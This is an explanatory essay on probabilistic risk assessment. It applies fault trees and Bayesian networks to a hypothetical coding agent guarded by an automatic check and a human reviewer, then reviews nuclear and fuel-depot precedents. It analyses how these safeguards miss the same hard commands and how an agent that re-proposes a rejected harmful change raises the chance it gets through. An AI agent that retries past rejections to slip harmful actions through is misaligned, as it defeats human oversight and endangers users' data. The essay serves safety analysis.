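# Using Bayesian networks and fault trees to assess failure risk in AI deployment pipelines

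## Fault trees, Bayesian networks and the parts of an AI deployment pipeline

Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods for estimating how likely and how severe accidents are. Engineers use it when accidents are too rare to count. They break the accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure, give each failure a probability and combine the probabilities. One of the main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of smaller failures. Another is the Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain variables that can represent the same logic and also show how the failures depend on one another. The first large use of fault trees was in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the risks of American nuclear power plants. The aerospace and chemical industries later refined the methods.

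Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, adapt fault trees and Bayesian networks to artificial intelligence. They use them both to lay out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and to estimate how likely and how severe each path is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, are more cautious. The classical method assumes that analysts can list the ways a system fails before it fails. That assumption holds reasonably well for a reactor, but much less well for a language model that takes requests of every kind and whose errors can look like good answers. Both groups still support using the method, with changes. Jackson and colleagues also argue for assessing the whole AI system, including its tools and surrounding software, because the risk does not arise from the model alone.

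### A coding agent and a production database

Suppose a company lets a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code on its own, change its production database, the live records its customers rely on. An engineer asks the agent to remove duplicate customer records. A language model reads the request and proposes a command. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes messages and retries failed calls. It sends the command to an action check, which is an automatic rule or a second AI model that examines the command before it runs. If the command passes, a human reviewer approves or rejects it. The organization decides what the agent may access, which check to install and how many approvals one reviewer must handle per hour. The deployment pipeline is everything between the request and its effect on the database, including the organization.

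The unwanted event is that a harmful command runs, for example one that deletes genuine records along with the duplicates. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful action on 1 task in 1,000, the check misses 10% of harmful actions, and the reviewer misses 20%. These two percentages are probabilities of failure on demand, meaning the chance that a safeguard fails when needed. Suppose also that in 0.1% of cases a fault in the scaffold skips both safeguards, for example because a retry after a timeout sends the command straight to the database.

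The figures are made up, and a real company would have trouble getting them. It could count failures in tests, but the counts would apply only if the operational profile (the mix of inputs a system receives in real use) were close to the mix in the tests. Where it had no data, it would need elicited probabilities, which are estimates obtained from experts through a set procedure.

Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's textbook on the method, advise analysts to stop dividing a system when they reach component failures for which they can obtain data. Analysts reach that point early with a language model. As Touzet and colleagues note, developers do not assemble such a model from parts that they designed and can interpret individually, so it contains no equivalent of a relay or a valve with its own failure rate. The analyst therefore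 treats "the agent proposes a harmful action" as a single event and counts how often it occurs by observing the agent's behavior.

### Building the fault tree

A fault tree has an unwanted event, called the top event, at its head. Below it, gates connect each event to its causes. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the gate's inputs occur, and the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one input does. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

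For the coding agent, write H for a harmful proposal, S for the scaffold fault, C for a miss by the check and R for a miss by the reviewer. Harm requires a harmful proposal, and the check must fail to stop it, and the reviewer must fail to stop it. The check fails to stop it if the scaffold skips the check or the check misses; the same goes for the reviewer. With a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, the top event T is

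T = H · (S + C) · (S + R)

The two brackets look like two separate lines of defence. Multiplying them out gives S · S + S · R + C · S + C · R. Since "S and S" is just S, and S alone already covers every combination that contains it, the whole expression shrinks to

T = H · (S + C · R)

The remaining combinations are the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic failures that are enough to cause the top event. One is a harmful proposal combined with a scaffold fault. The other is a harmful proposal that both the check and the reviewer miss. In their chapter on Boolean algebra, Vesely and colleagues work through a tree with the same structure for a reactor's water supply. Water stops if one valve fails closed or if both pumps fail to run. The valve failure defeats the redundancy of the two pumps, as the scaffold fault defeats that of the check and the reviewer.

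If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities:

- H and S: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- H, C and R: 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002

The sum is 0.000021, or 2.1 harmful changes per 100,000 tasks. It double-counts the cases in which both cut sets occur. Correcting for this gives 2.098 per 100,000, so the sum is a close approximation, as it usually is when the events are rare.

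Skipping the reduction step and treating the two appearances of S as separate faults would give 2.03 per 100,000, which is close enough to the correct figure to escape notice. With better safeguards, the same error would be serious. If the check and the reviewer each missed only 1 case in 1,000, it would understate the risk about 250-fold, because nearly all the remaining risk would then come from the scaffold.

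It is even easier to leave a fault out altogether. Vesely and colleagues often set their students an exercise about a pressure tank that ruptures when its pump runs too long. The most common error was to go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch, which is meant to stop the pump. Students who did so missed a relay whose failure is enough by itself to burst the tank, and which accounts for 86% of the calculated risk. Anyone who explains an AI accident by saying that the check and the reviewer both missed it is making the same error. Vesely and colleagues acknowledge in the handbook that a tree contains only the faults the analyst judged most credible. The objection from Jackson and colleagues is also strongest here, because calculation cannot make up for a branch missing from the tree.

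An event tree works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. It starts from one initiating event and runs forward through the success or failure of each safeguard, as University of Idaho's *Event trees* explains. In a million tasks, the agent makes 1,000 harmful proposals. One goes straight through because of the scaffold fault. The other 999 reach the check, which stops about 899 and misses about 100. The reviewer rejects about 80 of those and approves about 20. That makes 21 harmful changes per million tasks, the same answer as before. The event tree also shows that the reviewer sees only the harmful actions that the check has missed. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's miss rate for these is the same as the average for all harmful actions.

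### Turning the tree into a network

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. A variable without causes, called a root, has unconditional probabilities instead. The probability of any complete assignment of values to the variables is the product of each variable's probability given the values of its direct causes.

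*Improving the analysis of dependable systems* (Bobbio and Portinale, 2001) showed that any fault tree maps directly into a Bayesian network. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013), a 1999 conference paper put online in 2013, sets out the steps. Each basic event becomes a single root variable with the event's probability, even if the event appears in several places in the tree. Each gate becomes a variable with arrows from the gate's inputs and a probability table containing only zeros and ones.

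For the coding agent, this gives four roots, with probabilities 0.001 for H, 0.001 for S, 0.1 for C and 0.2 for R. A variable for "the check does not stop the action" has arrows from S and C. Its table has four rows, with a 0 where neither fault is present and a 1 in the other three. The corresponding variable for the reviewer has arrows from S and R. The top event has arrows from H and these two variables. Its table has seven zeros and a single 1, in the row where all three are true. Because S is one root with two arrows, it can't be counted twice, as it could be in a careless reading of the tree. Summing over all combinations again gives 2.098 per 100,000. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) similarly translates a tree into equations, one for each node, and proves that their solution matches the tree for every combination of basic failures.

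The network only starts to add to the answer when there is evidence to update on. The updated probability of a cause is the probability of the cause and the evidence occurring together, divided by the total probability of the evidence. Politecnico di Milano's *Bayesian Networks* (2025), a set of lecture slides, uses a fire-alarm exercise to show how counterintuitive the result can be. Fires have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the alarm always sounds in a fire and sounds 0.5% of the time without one. When it sounds, the probability of a fire is still only about 2%. An investigator can use the same rule to judge how strongly to suspect the coding agent's scaffold. Before any incident, the probability of a scaffold fault on a given task is 0.1%. After a harmful change, it is 0.000001 divided by 0.00002098, or about 4.8%.

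Portinale and Bobbio tried this on an industrial controller that processes a signal through three parallel channels and takes a majority vote. Before any system failure, one of its input units is slightly more likely to be faulty than one of its output units (10.6% against 9.3%). Once the system has failed, the order reverses, to 17.2% for the input unit and 20.4% for the output unit, because the controller has more redundancy on its input side, so a fault there is less likely to bring it down. A repair crew relying on the original failure rates would therefore check the two units in the wrong order.

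The tables can also hold probabilities between zero and one, and the variables can have more than two states. In the same example controller, a power supply can be working, dead or producing too high a voltage. A dead supply always makes a processor fail, and an over-voltage does so two times in three. In an AI pipeline, the reviewer could likewise be attentive, hurried or absent, with a different miss rate for each state. One way to include the organization in the model is to make the staffing level it sets a root variable, with an arrow to the reviewer's state.

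### A cause that the check and the reviewer share

All the calculations above assume that the check and the reviewer miss different things. Suppose that one harmful action in ten is hard to recognize. Perhaps the command looks routine and does damage only because of a setting elsewhere in the database. Both safeguards do worse on such actions.

| Type of harmful action | Share | Check misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss | Share × both miss |
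|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 65% | 35.75% | 3.575% |
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% | 0.675% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | – | 4.25% |

The overall miss rates are still 10% for the check (0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5%) and 20% for the reviewer (0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15%), so a company that tested each safeguard separately would see no difference. But the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that both safeguards miss, has risen from 2% to 4.25%.

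The calculation now needs to include the scaffold fault again. A harmful proposal leads to harm if the scaffold skips the safeguards (probability 0.001), or if the scaffold runs them and both miss the proposal (0.999 × 0.0425 = 0.0424575). The total is 0.0434575. Multiplying this by the 1-in-1,000 chance of a harmful proposal gives about 4.3 harmful changes per 100,000 tasks, roughly twice the earlier figure.

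Representing this in the network takes one more root node, the difficulty of the action, with arrows to the check's miss and the reviewer's miss. The network can then also update the probability that an action was hard, given that it did damage. Among harmful proposals, the probability that an action is hard and also gets through is 0.1 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.3575) = 0.0358143. Dividing this by 0.0434575, the overall probability that a harmful proposal gets through, shows that hard actions make up about 82% of the harmful actions that get through, though they are only 10% of those the agent proposes.

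The shared cause also affects how much a better check helps. Suppose a supplier offers a new check that catches every easy case but is no better on hard ones. Its overall miss rate is 5.5%, close to half the old rate. If misses were independent, the new check would cut harm by over 40%, from 2.1 to 1.2 per 100,000. With the shared cause, it cuts harm by about 15%, from 4.3 to 3.7, because the reviewer was already catching most of the easy cases. Harm also depends on the agent's tasks. If the company keeps the original model, check and reviewer but gives the agent new work in which two in ten harmful actions are hard, harm rises from 4.3 to 7.8 per 100,000.

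Portinale and Bobbio call the independence assumption the major weak point of fault trees. They overstate the problem when they say that a tree cannot represent one component's failure bringing on another's, because the handbook already told analysts to define the second input of an AND gate, where necessary, as "input B given the occurrence of A". Here, 55% of the actions that pass the check are hard, so the reviewer misses 0.55 × 65% + 0.45 × 15% = 42.5% of all the actions that pass. Using 42.5% in the tree instead of 20% gives 4.3. But the analyst must know the 42.5% beforehand, and the tree doesn't show that difficulty is the reason for it. The network includes difficulty as a separate variable, so an analyst can change it or learn about it from an incident.

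Engineers call the failure of several components for one shared reason a common-cause failure. One of the handbook's examples has a minimal cut set of four failures, three of them in timers. Vesely and colleagues point out that if the timers are identical and a single cause can disable all three, the combination effectively needs only two failures. Engineers usually measure this problem with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its backups. Suppose two identical safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. With a beta factor of 10%, the shared cause alone defeats the pair once in 10,000 demands, which is a hundred times as often, and this ratio grows as the individual safeguards become more reliable.

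The beta factor fits the coding agent less well because it assumes a cause that disables both components, whereas a hard action only makes each safeguard more likely to miss. A cause that disabled both safeguards would have to affect about 3% of harmful actions to produce the same joint miss rate of 4.25%. That is 30% of the check's misses but only 15% of the reviewer's, so two safeguards with different miss rates need two beta factors. Testing the safeguards separately gives neither factor. The overlap between the misses of real rule filters and AI judges has to be measured.

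### Large tables and feedback loops

A yes-or-no variable with n yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 2^n combinations, so each added cause doubles that number. The reviewer's miss rate needs two numbers if it depends on difficulty alone, 1,024 if it depends on ten factors (time of day, length of the command, workload and so on), and over a million if it depends on twenty. With three grades per factor, ten factors have 59,049 combinations. A computer can fill in the tables that come from a fault tree because their zeros and ones follow a rule. A table describing human attention has no such rule, and most of its rows would describe combinations that nobody has ever observed. Jackson and colleagues list this problem among the main limits of Bayesian networks for AI risk, together with the computing effort and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts.

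One remedy is the noisy-OR gate, which Portinale and Bobbio use in their controller. It assigns each cause the probability that it would produce the failure when acting alone, and assumes that the causes act independently. If two supplies at over-voltage each have a two-in-three chance of damaging a processor, together they damage it with probability 1 − (1/3 × 1/3), or 89%. Ten causes require ten numbers, plus an optional one for causes missing from the model. However, the gate can't represent causes that are more likely to produce a failure together than their separate probabilities imply, such as a tired reviewer and an unusually long command.

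A standard Bayesian network, however large, cannot contain feedback loops. The rule of multiplying one factor per variable works only if the variables can be ordered so that every cause comes before its effects. Suppose that careful reviewers report what the check misses, so engineers keep the check strict exactly when reviewers are careful, but reviewers relax exactly when the check is strict. Each habit makes sense by itself and fits in a small table of zeros and ones, but every one of the four combinations (check strict or not, reviewers careful or not) violates one of the tables. The product therefore gives each combination a probability of 0, and the total is 0 instead of 1. If reviewers were instead careful exactly when the check was strict, two combinations would satisfy both tables, each with probability 1, and the total would be 2.

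In practice, the reviewers relax one month and the engineers react the next. A dynamic Bayesian network represents this delay with a separate copy of each variable for each period and arrows that run only forward in time. This removes the loop, but it adds variables and requires knowing how quickly people react.

The coding agent has a faster loop of the same kind. When the reviewer rejects a command, the scaffold reports the rejection to the model, which tries again. The analyst can unroll this loop into a first, second and third attempt. If the agent attempts the same harmful change three times, and the safeguards have an independent 2% chance of missing it each time, the change gets through about 6% of the time. If the change is a hard action and stays hard however the agent rewords it, each attempt has a 35.75% chance of getting through, and the three together have about a 73% chance.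 To use this risk model, the company would have to know how often the agent makes another harmful proposal after a rejection, which a test that stops at the first answer does not measure.

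## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and how its estimates fared

The Reactor Safety Study, better known as WASH-1400, attempted to calculate the probability of an accident that no American commercial power plant had ever had. Earlier estimates of that probability were little more than opinion. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor accident in which the cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment all failed could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The commission conceded that nobody would ever know the exact value.

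In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to replace the poll with a calculation. His team of about 60 people took three years. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation in January 1975, published the results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The team put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and liquefies, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

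### How the team reached 1 in 20,000

Rasmussen's team analyzed two plants, Surry 1 in Virginia and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, which represent the two main American reactor types. It then extended the results to the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980. The team originally planned to use only fault trees, but these worked well for a single safety system and poorly for accidents in which several systems interact. It therefore laid out the accidents as event trees and used fault trees to calculate how often each system would fail.

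In the team's simplified example, a large pipe breaks. The tree then branches on whether each of four systems works: electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactive material from the air inside the containment building, and the containment building itself. Four systems that each work or fail give 16 paths, but none of the others work without electric power. That dependency and a second one like it leave only seven paths. Pruning the tree often raised the calculated risk, because one system's failure probability replaced the product of several probabilities.

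The Reactor Safety Study estimated how often a loss of grid power would lead to a core melt by multiplying three numbers. Based on records, grid power was lost about 0.2 times per reactor-year. The backup system that supplies cooling water would then fail 1.5 times in 10,000, and in 20% of cases grid power would not return in time to prevent a melt. The result was 6 core melts per million reactor-years. With grid power available, the backup system would have failed only 0.4 times in 10,000. In the fault tree, much of the difference came from the site's two reactors sharing a diesel generator that could serve only one of them in a blackout.

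Most of the failure rates came from outside the nuclear industry. A few hundred reactor-years of operation were not enough to estimate rates for individual pumps and valves, so the team collected records from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants, where similar parts work under similar conditions. Specialists then raised the rates for parts that would face radiation or hot steam in an accident. Typical rates were still uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100, and a few by a factor of 1,000. The team used Monte Carlo simulation to carry these ranges through to the result, drawing every rate at random from its range, recalculating, and repeating this many times.

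The Reactor Safety Study included mistakes by operators and maintenance crews in its fault trees as basic events, and these were often more likely than the mechanical faults beside them. After a large pipe break, for instance, an operator has to realign the emergency cooling system once its first phase ends. The estimated chance that the next phase would fail came largely from possible operator error in this step. The team also looked for mistakes that could disable several parts at once, such as one crew servicing all the backups at the same time.

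The Reactor Safety Study had no single method for common-cause failures. Where the fault trees showed a shared part, the team modeled the link directly, but elsewhere it sometimes had to pick a number between two extremes. Suppose an earthquake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling any one safety system. Two systems would both fail once in a million such earthquakes if they were independent, and once in 1,000 if they always failed together. The team took the geometric mean, about 3 in 100,000, and gave it an uncertainty factor of 30 either way. It did not base this estimate on measurements of how two systems respond to the same earthquake.

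The study's most useful result was its ranking of the ways a core could melt. For Surry, the team attributed about 20 core melts per million reactor-years to holes between half an inch and two inches across, and only 3 per million to holes of more than six inches, because small holes are ten times as common and the emergency cooling was hardly more reliable against them. The fault trees also drew attention to two valves in series that kept high-pressure reactor water out of a low-pressure cooling system. If one failed, nobody could tell, so the plant might run for years with only the other working. Failure of both valves was the main contributor to the largest releases from that type of reactor, and the team calculated that testing each valve monthly would make this failure about 20 times less likely.

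### The fire at Browns Ferry

In March 1975, while the team was finishing its work, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables and set fire to the foam seal. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables. One of the plant's reactors lost its emergency core cooling systems at the same time because their cables ran close together. Operators kept the core under water with pumps that were not part of the emergency system.

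Rasmussen's team had judged, without a calculation, that fires would add little to the risk, partly because the design rules required cables to be separated. After the Browns Ferry accident, the team estimated how close the fire had come to melting a core, and from that put the rate of fire-induced melts at about 1 per 100,000 reactor-years, or 20% of the total from all other causes. The team concluded that its original judgment still held, but admitted that an estimate based on one fire might not apply to others. That conclusion was generous, since the new figure was three times the one for large pipe breaks at Surry and the study's trees had no branch for fires.

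### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The executive summary, the part most people read, compared reactors with everyday dangers. It estimated that an accident killing a thousand people at any of 100 plants was about as likely as a meteorite killing a thousand people, roughly once in a million years. It gave the probabilities an uncertainty of only a factor of five in either direction. After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with misgivings, the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

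Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but criticized how Rasmussen's team had applied it. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. It might have been too low because the team treated common causes weakly and because fault trees, which nobody can prove complete, might have had gaps. It might have been too high because the team gave no credit for improvisation like that which saved Browns Ferry, and often chose pessimistic values out of regulatory habit. The reviewers were sure that the error ranges were far too narrow, and they were unconvinced that fires and earthquakes contributed so little. Lewis repeated the point about uncertainty on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed with it.

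One member of the group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, had a more basic doubt about whether any such calculation could justify high confidence in a rate well below the limit set by experience. In 1975 that limit was very loose. Plants of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which rules out (at 95% confidence) only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was about 300 times lower than this limit, and that reduction came entirely from its event and fault trees.

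Defenders of the study argued mostly about whether its estimates were too high or too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's mean was too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. According to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, thought the ranges were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated".

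The regulator agreed with Lewis. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in January in which the commissioners withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and called the estimate of overall risk unreliable. Staff could still use the study's method to rank accident sequences and compare designs, but they could not make the study's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

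Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. A relief valve opened and failed to close, so coolant drained out. The operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity escaped. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, Thomas Wellock credits the accident with reviving risk assessment, because Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a melt. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect that finding.

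One accident of the expected kind supports the study's ranking but can't confirm its estimated frequencies. The method received closer scrutiny in 1989, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a special committee to review the draft of a successor study of five plants.

### Predicted and observed core melts

American regulators later adopted a benchmark of 1 core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years for a plant's calculated risk. That is twice the rate that Rasmussen's team calculated for core melts, a slightly narrower category. A single plant's history can't show whether it meets the benchmark, because a reactor with exactly that rate of core damage would have a 99.6% chance of running for 40 years without any.

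Worldwide, power reactors had operated for about 20,000 reactor-years by 2024, and five large cores had melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The 1975 rate implies one expected event in that time, and the benchmark rate implies two.

| What counts as an event | Events | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 10,000 |
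|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each melted core | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% | 5% |
| Each accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% | 32% |
| Each accident except Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 59% |

These chances assume independent events at a constant rate, and for simplicity the last row keeps the same number of reactor-years. The independence assumption fails for the first row because a single tsunami led to three of the five core melts. Counting accidents instead of core melts is fairer, but there were only three accidents, which is a tiny sample.

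Analysts also disagree about which reactors to pool. Chernobyl had a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, so its accident may be weak evidence about the risk at Surry. American plants alone have had one large core melt in roughly 4,500 reactor-years, which had about a 20% chance of happening at the 1975 rate. But one event in that time is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 180,000 per reactor-year. Those who favor pooling can reply that any plant can be called unusual after a meltdown, and that excluding plants for this reason would make any safety record look good. Including smaller accidents, such as the partial fuel melts at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise the count further.

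Rasmussen's team advised against applying its results to more than 100 reactors or beyond about five years, because it expected plants to become safer. Its estimates implied only a 1 in 40 chance of a core melt within those limits, but one happened in the fourth year.

Fukushima exposed a different weakness in the study. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded the emergency generators and switchgear. The site was designed for less than 6 meters. The 1975 fault trees already included loss of the grid followed by loss of the backup generators, but the study had dismissed tidal waves as a negligible risk because coastal plants must be designed for the largest waves that can be expected. The study did not cover Japanese plants, but the same reasoning could have hidden the danger there, since it depends on a correct estimate of how often the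 sea will exceed the design limit.

The Union of Concerned Scientists made a related complaint, that risk studies of American nuclear plants assumed that aging does no damage, that reactor vessels cannot fail, and that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

### Carrying the argument over to AI

SaferAI, where most of Touzet and colleagues work, has built its own models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its researchers cite this history as a reason to put numbers on AI risk now, even poor ones. They argue that analysts who give explicit numbers have to write down their assumptions, which critics can then attack. Numbers also allow a regulator to set a threshold such as 1 in 10,000, and they can reveal neglected accident sequences, as happened with small leaks before Three Mile Island.

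The nuclear record best supports the point about neglected sequences. Ranking needs only rough numbers, and the commissioners still trusted the method for comparisons after they stopped trusting its estimate of total risk. However, the team that ranked small leaks high also dismissed fires and tidal waves. Criticism improved the method, but slowly, because the report was hard to follow. Lewis and colleagues spent a year on it and called it "inscrutable". The record gives less support to thresholds. A limit on total risk depends on the kind of number that the commissioners rejected in 1979, and a plant can appear to meet the limit only because the analyst left out a hazard.

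Rasmussen's team also had advantages that the analyst of an AI pipeline lacks. The two plants it studied were based on designs begun in 1966 and would run for decades, whereas a company can replace the language model behind its coding agent several times a year and rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon. The team could also use failure rates from chemical plants, because a valve does much the same job in either kind of plant, but a miss rate measured on one company's commands may be badly wrong for another's.

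The team could also narrow its search by working backwards from melted fuel, which a large release of radioactivity requires. For the Surry type of reactor, the team reduced about 1,000 core-melt sequences to 38 cases for detailed calculation. The harms from a general-purpose language model share no single required condition from which analysts could work backwards.

In other respects AI is easier to study. Reactor analysts could not cause meltdowns to test their estimates, but a company can run its agent on thousands of test tasks overnight. If an analyst predicts 20 harmful changes per million tasks, a company that runs enough tasks will find out within months whether that is roughly right. And if the agent can do damage only by sending commands to one database, the analyst can work back from that single point, much as Rasmussen's team did. The nuclear precedent therefore fits a narrow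 pipeline with frequent, countable failures much better than rare catastrophes from a general-purpose model.

Reactor regulators never relied on probabilities alone. They required duplicate cooling systems and resistance to specified earthquakes, floods and tornadoes, regardless of the calculated chance that a plant would need them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment. Touzet and colleagues found a mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five fields they surveyed (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and recommend the same mixture for AI. They think the obstacle is that developers cannot yet prove that a trained model will never behave in a given way.

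The software around the model is easier to constrain. The company with the coding agent could make its database refuse any command that lacks signed approval from both the check and the reviewer. The scaffold fault could then no longer cause harm, however often it occurred. With the earlier invented figures, including the hard-to-recognize actions, harmful changes would fall only from about 4.35 to 4.25 per 100,000 tasks, because the check and the reviewer would still miss the same commands. Denying the agent permission to delete records would prevent far more harm, but the agent could then no longer remove the duplicates.

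## Process plants: the Buncefield tank overfill and the independence of protection layers

A study on the scale of Rasmussen's would cost too much to do for every tank at a fuel depot. Operators of such sites often use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) instead. LOPA follows one accident path at a time and fits on a spreadsheet. The analyst estimates how often an initiating event, such as a mistake in filling a tank, would occur, then multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand. The result is the frequency of the accident, which the analyst compares with a target. In an event tree, the accident is the path on which every safeguard fails.

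Suppose that mistakes at a depot would overfill a petrol tank once every 100 years if nothing stopped them. An alarm driven by the tank's level gauge alerts an operator, who closes the valve. The gauge fails on 10% of demands and the operator fails to act on 10% of alarms, so this layer fails on 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of demands. A separate switch, which closes the valve automatically, fails on 10% of demands. The tank then overflows 0.01 × 0.19 × 0.1 = 0.00019 times a year. If half of all overflows ignite and one fire in ten kills somebody, there will be an average of 9.5 fatal accidents per million years. To meet a target of one per million years, the depot needs a further layer that fails on at most about 10% of demands.

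The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so the method has rules about what counts as a layer. A safeguard must be able to stop the accident by itself, which requires the analyst to include the whole chain from sensor to valve. It must not share equipment or people with the initiating event or with another layer. If a broken gauge starts the accident, the alarm driven by that gauge does not count as a layer. The plant must also keep auditable maintenance records for each safeguard.

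Other rules limit how much risk reduction a company can claim for a layer. Under BS EN 61511, the British edition of the process industry's standard for safety systems, a company can't claim that ordinary control equipment fails on fewer than one demand in ten. Analysts usually assume that a person responding to an alarm also fails one time in ten.

### How Tank 912 overflowed

On the evening of Saturday, December 10, 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with unleaded petrol from a pipeline. The COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in Britain, reconstructed the night in *Buncefield*. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck, so the control room reading stayed the same while the petrol kept rising. The gauge had three alarms set at increasing levels, but all three relied on the same reading, so none sounded.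 A separate high-level switch should then have closed the valves and set off its own alarm, but it was not working. At 5:37 a.m., petrol began to spill from vents in the roof.

The vapor spread into a cloud about 360 meters across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 liters had escaped. The explosion and the five-day fire injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the explosion happened early on a Sunday. The Construction Index's *Buncefield safety failings identified* (2011) gives an estimated economic cost of £894 million.

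The gauge had stuck 14 times since August 31, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never properly identified the cause. Supervisors did not use the site's defect log consistently, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. Fourteen failures in 102 days is about 50 a year. Several of the LOPA studies that other depots later produced used a rate of 0.1 dangerous gauge failures a year. Staff noticed many of the Buncefield failures, so not all were dangerous, but if one in ten had gone unnoticed during filling, the rate of dangerous failures would have been about five a year, 50 times the rate in those studies.

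The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and lowering it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the middle. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain this to Motherwell, whose staff apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it after a test.

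This fault undermines the usual way of calculating a switch's reliability. If a safeguard can fail without anyone noticing, its probability of failure on demand is roughly half its failure rate times the interval between tests, because a fault goes undetected for half the interval on average. A switch that fails 0.17 times a year would fail on 8.5% of demands with annual tests and 0.7% with monthly tests. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a test leaves the switch disabled, which could have happened at every test at Buncefield.

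The same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers oversaw both. An analyst could easily have missed these links and counted the two devices as independent, because they had separate sensors. Each device also made the weakness of the other seem tolerable. In 2004 the site kept Tank 912 in use for about three months after learning that its previous switch did not work. It ran another busy petrol tank without a working switch for at least nine months.

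The supervisors were also poorly placed to act as a protection layer. They used the alarms to decide when to stop filling, and sometimes let the level in a tank rise past the highest gauge alarm because storage space was short. The alarms had therefore become part of normal operation, and counting them as protection against its failure would have been double counting. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, at times totaling 84 hours in seven days. Their one screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. The supervisors did not know that the flow in the pipeline had risen from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour shortly before the explosion. The screen had an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Outside auditors had checked that the site had safety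 procedures but not whether staff followed them.

### The same mistakes in later studies

The association of British onshore pipeline operators (UKOPA, 2008) summarized the official response. Sites like Buncefield were to install automatic overfill protection "physically and electrically separate" from the gauge, and an industry task group proposed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for deciding how reliable it had to be. At Buncefield, the switch failed because no padlock held its lever in place, which separate wiring would not have prevented. The regulators then sampled the new assessments and found fundamental errors.

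The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a fuller review as research report RR716, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009). The reviewers collected figures from 15 studies and examined seven in detail. They did not check the companies' descriptions against the sites.

Many of the studies credited the same equipment or person more than once. At one company, the same operator appeared to respond to both the gauge alarm and the "independent" high-level alarm. At another, both alarms appeared to run through a single controller. A third counted the failure of its gauging system as an initiating event, then claimed credit for the alarms that this system operated.

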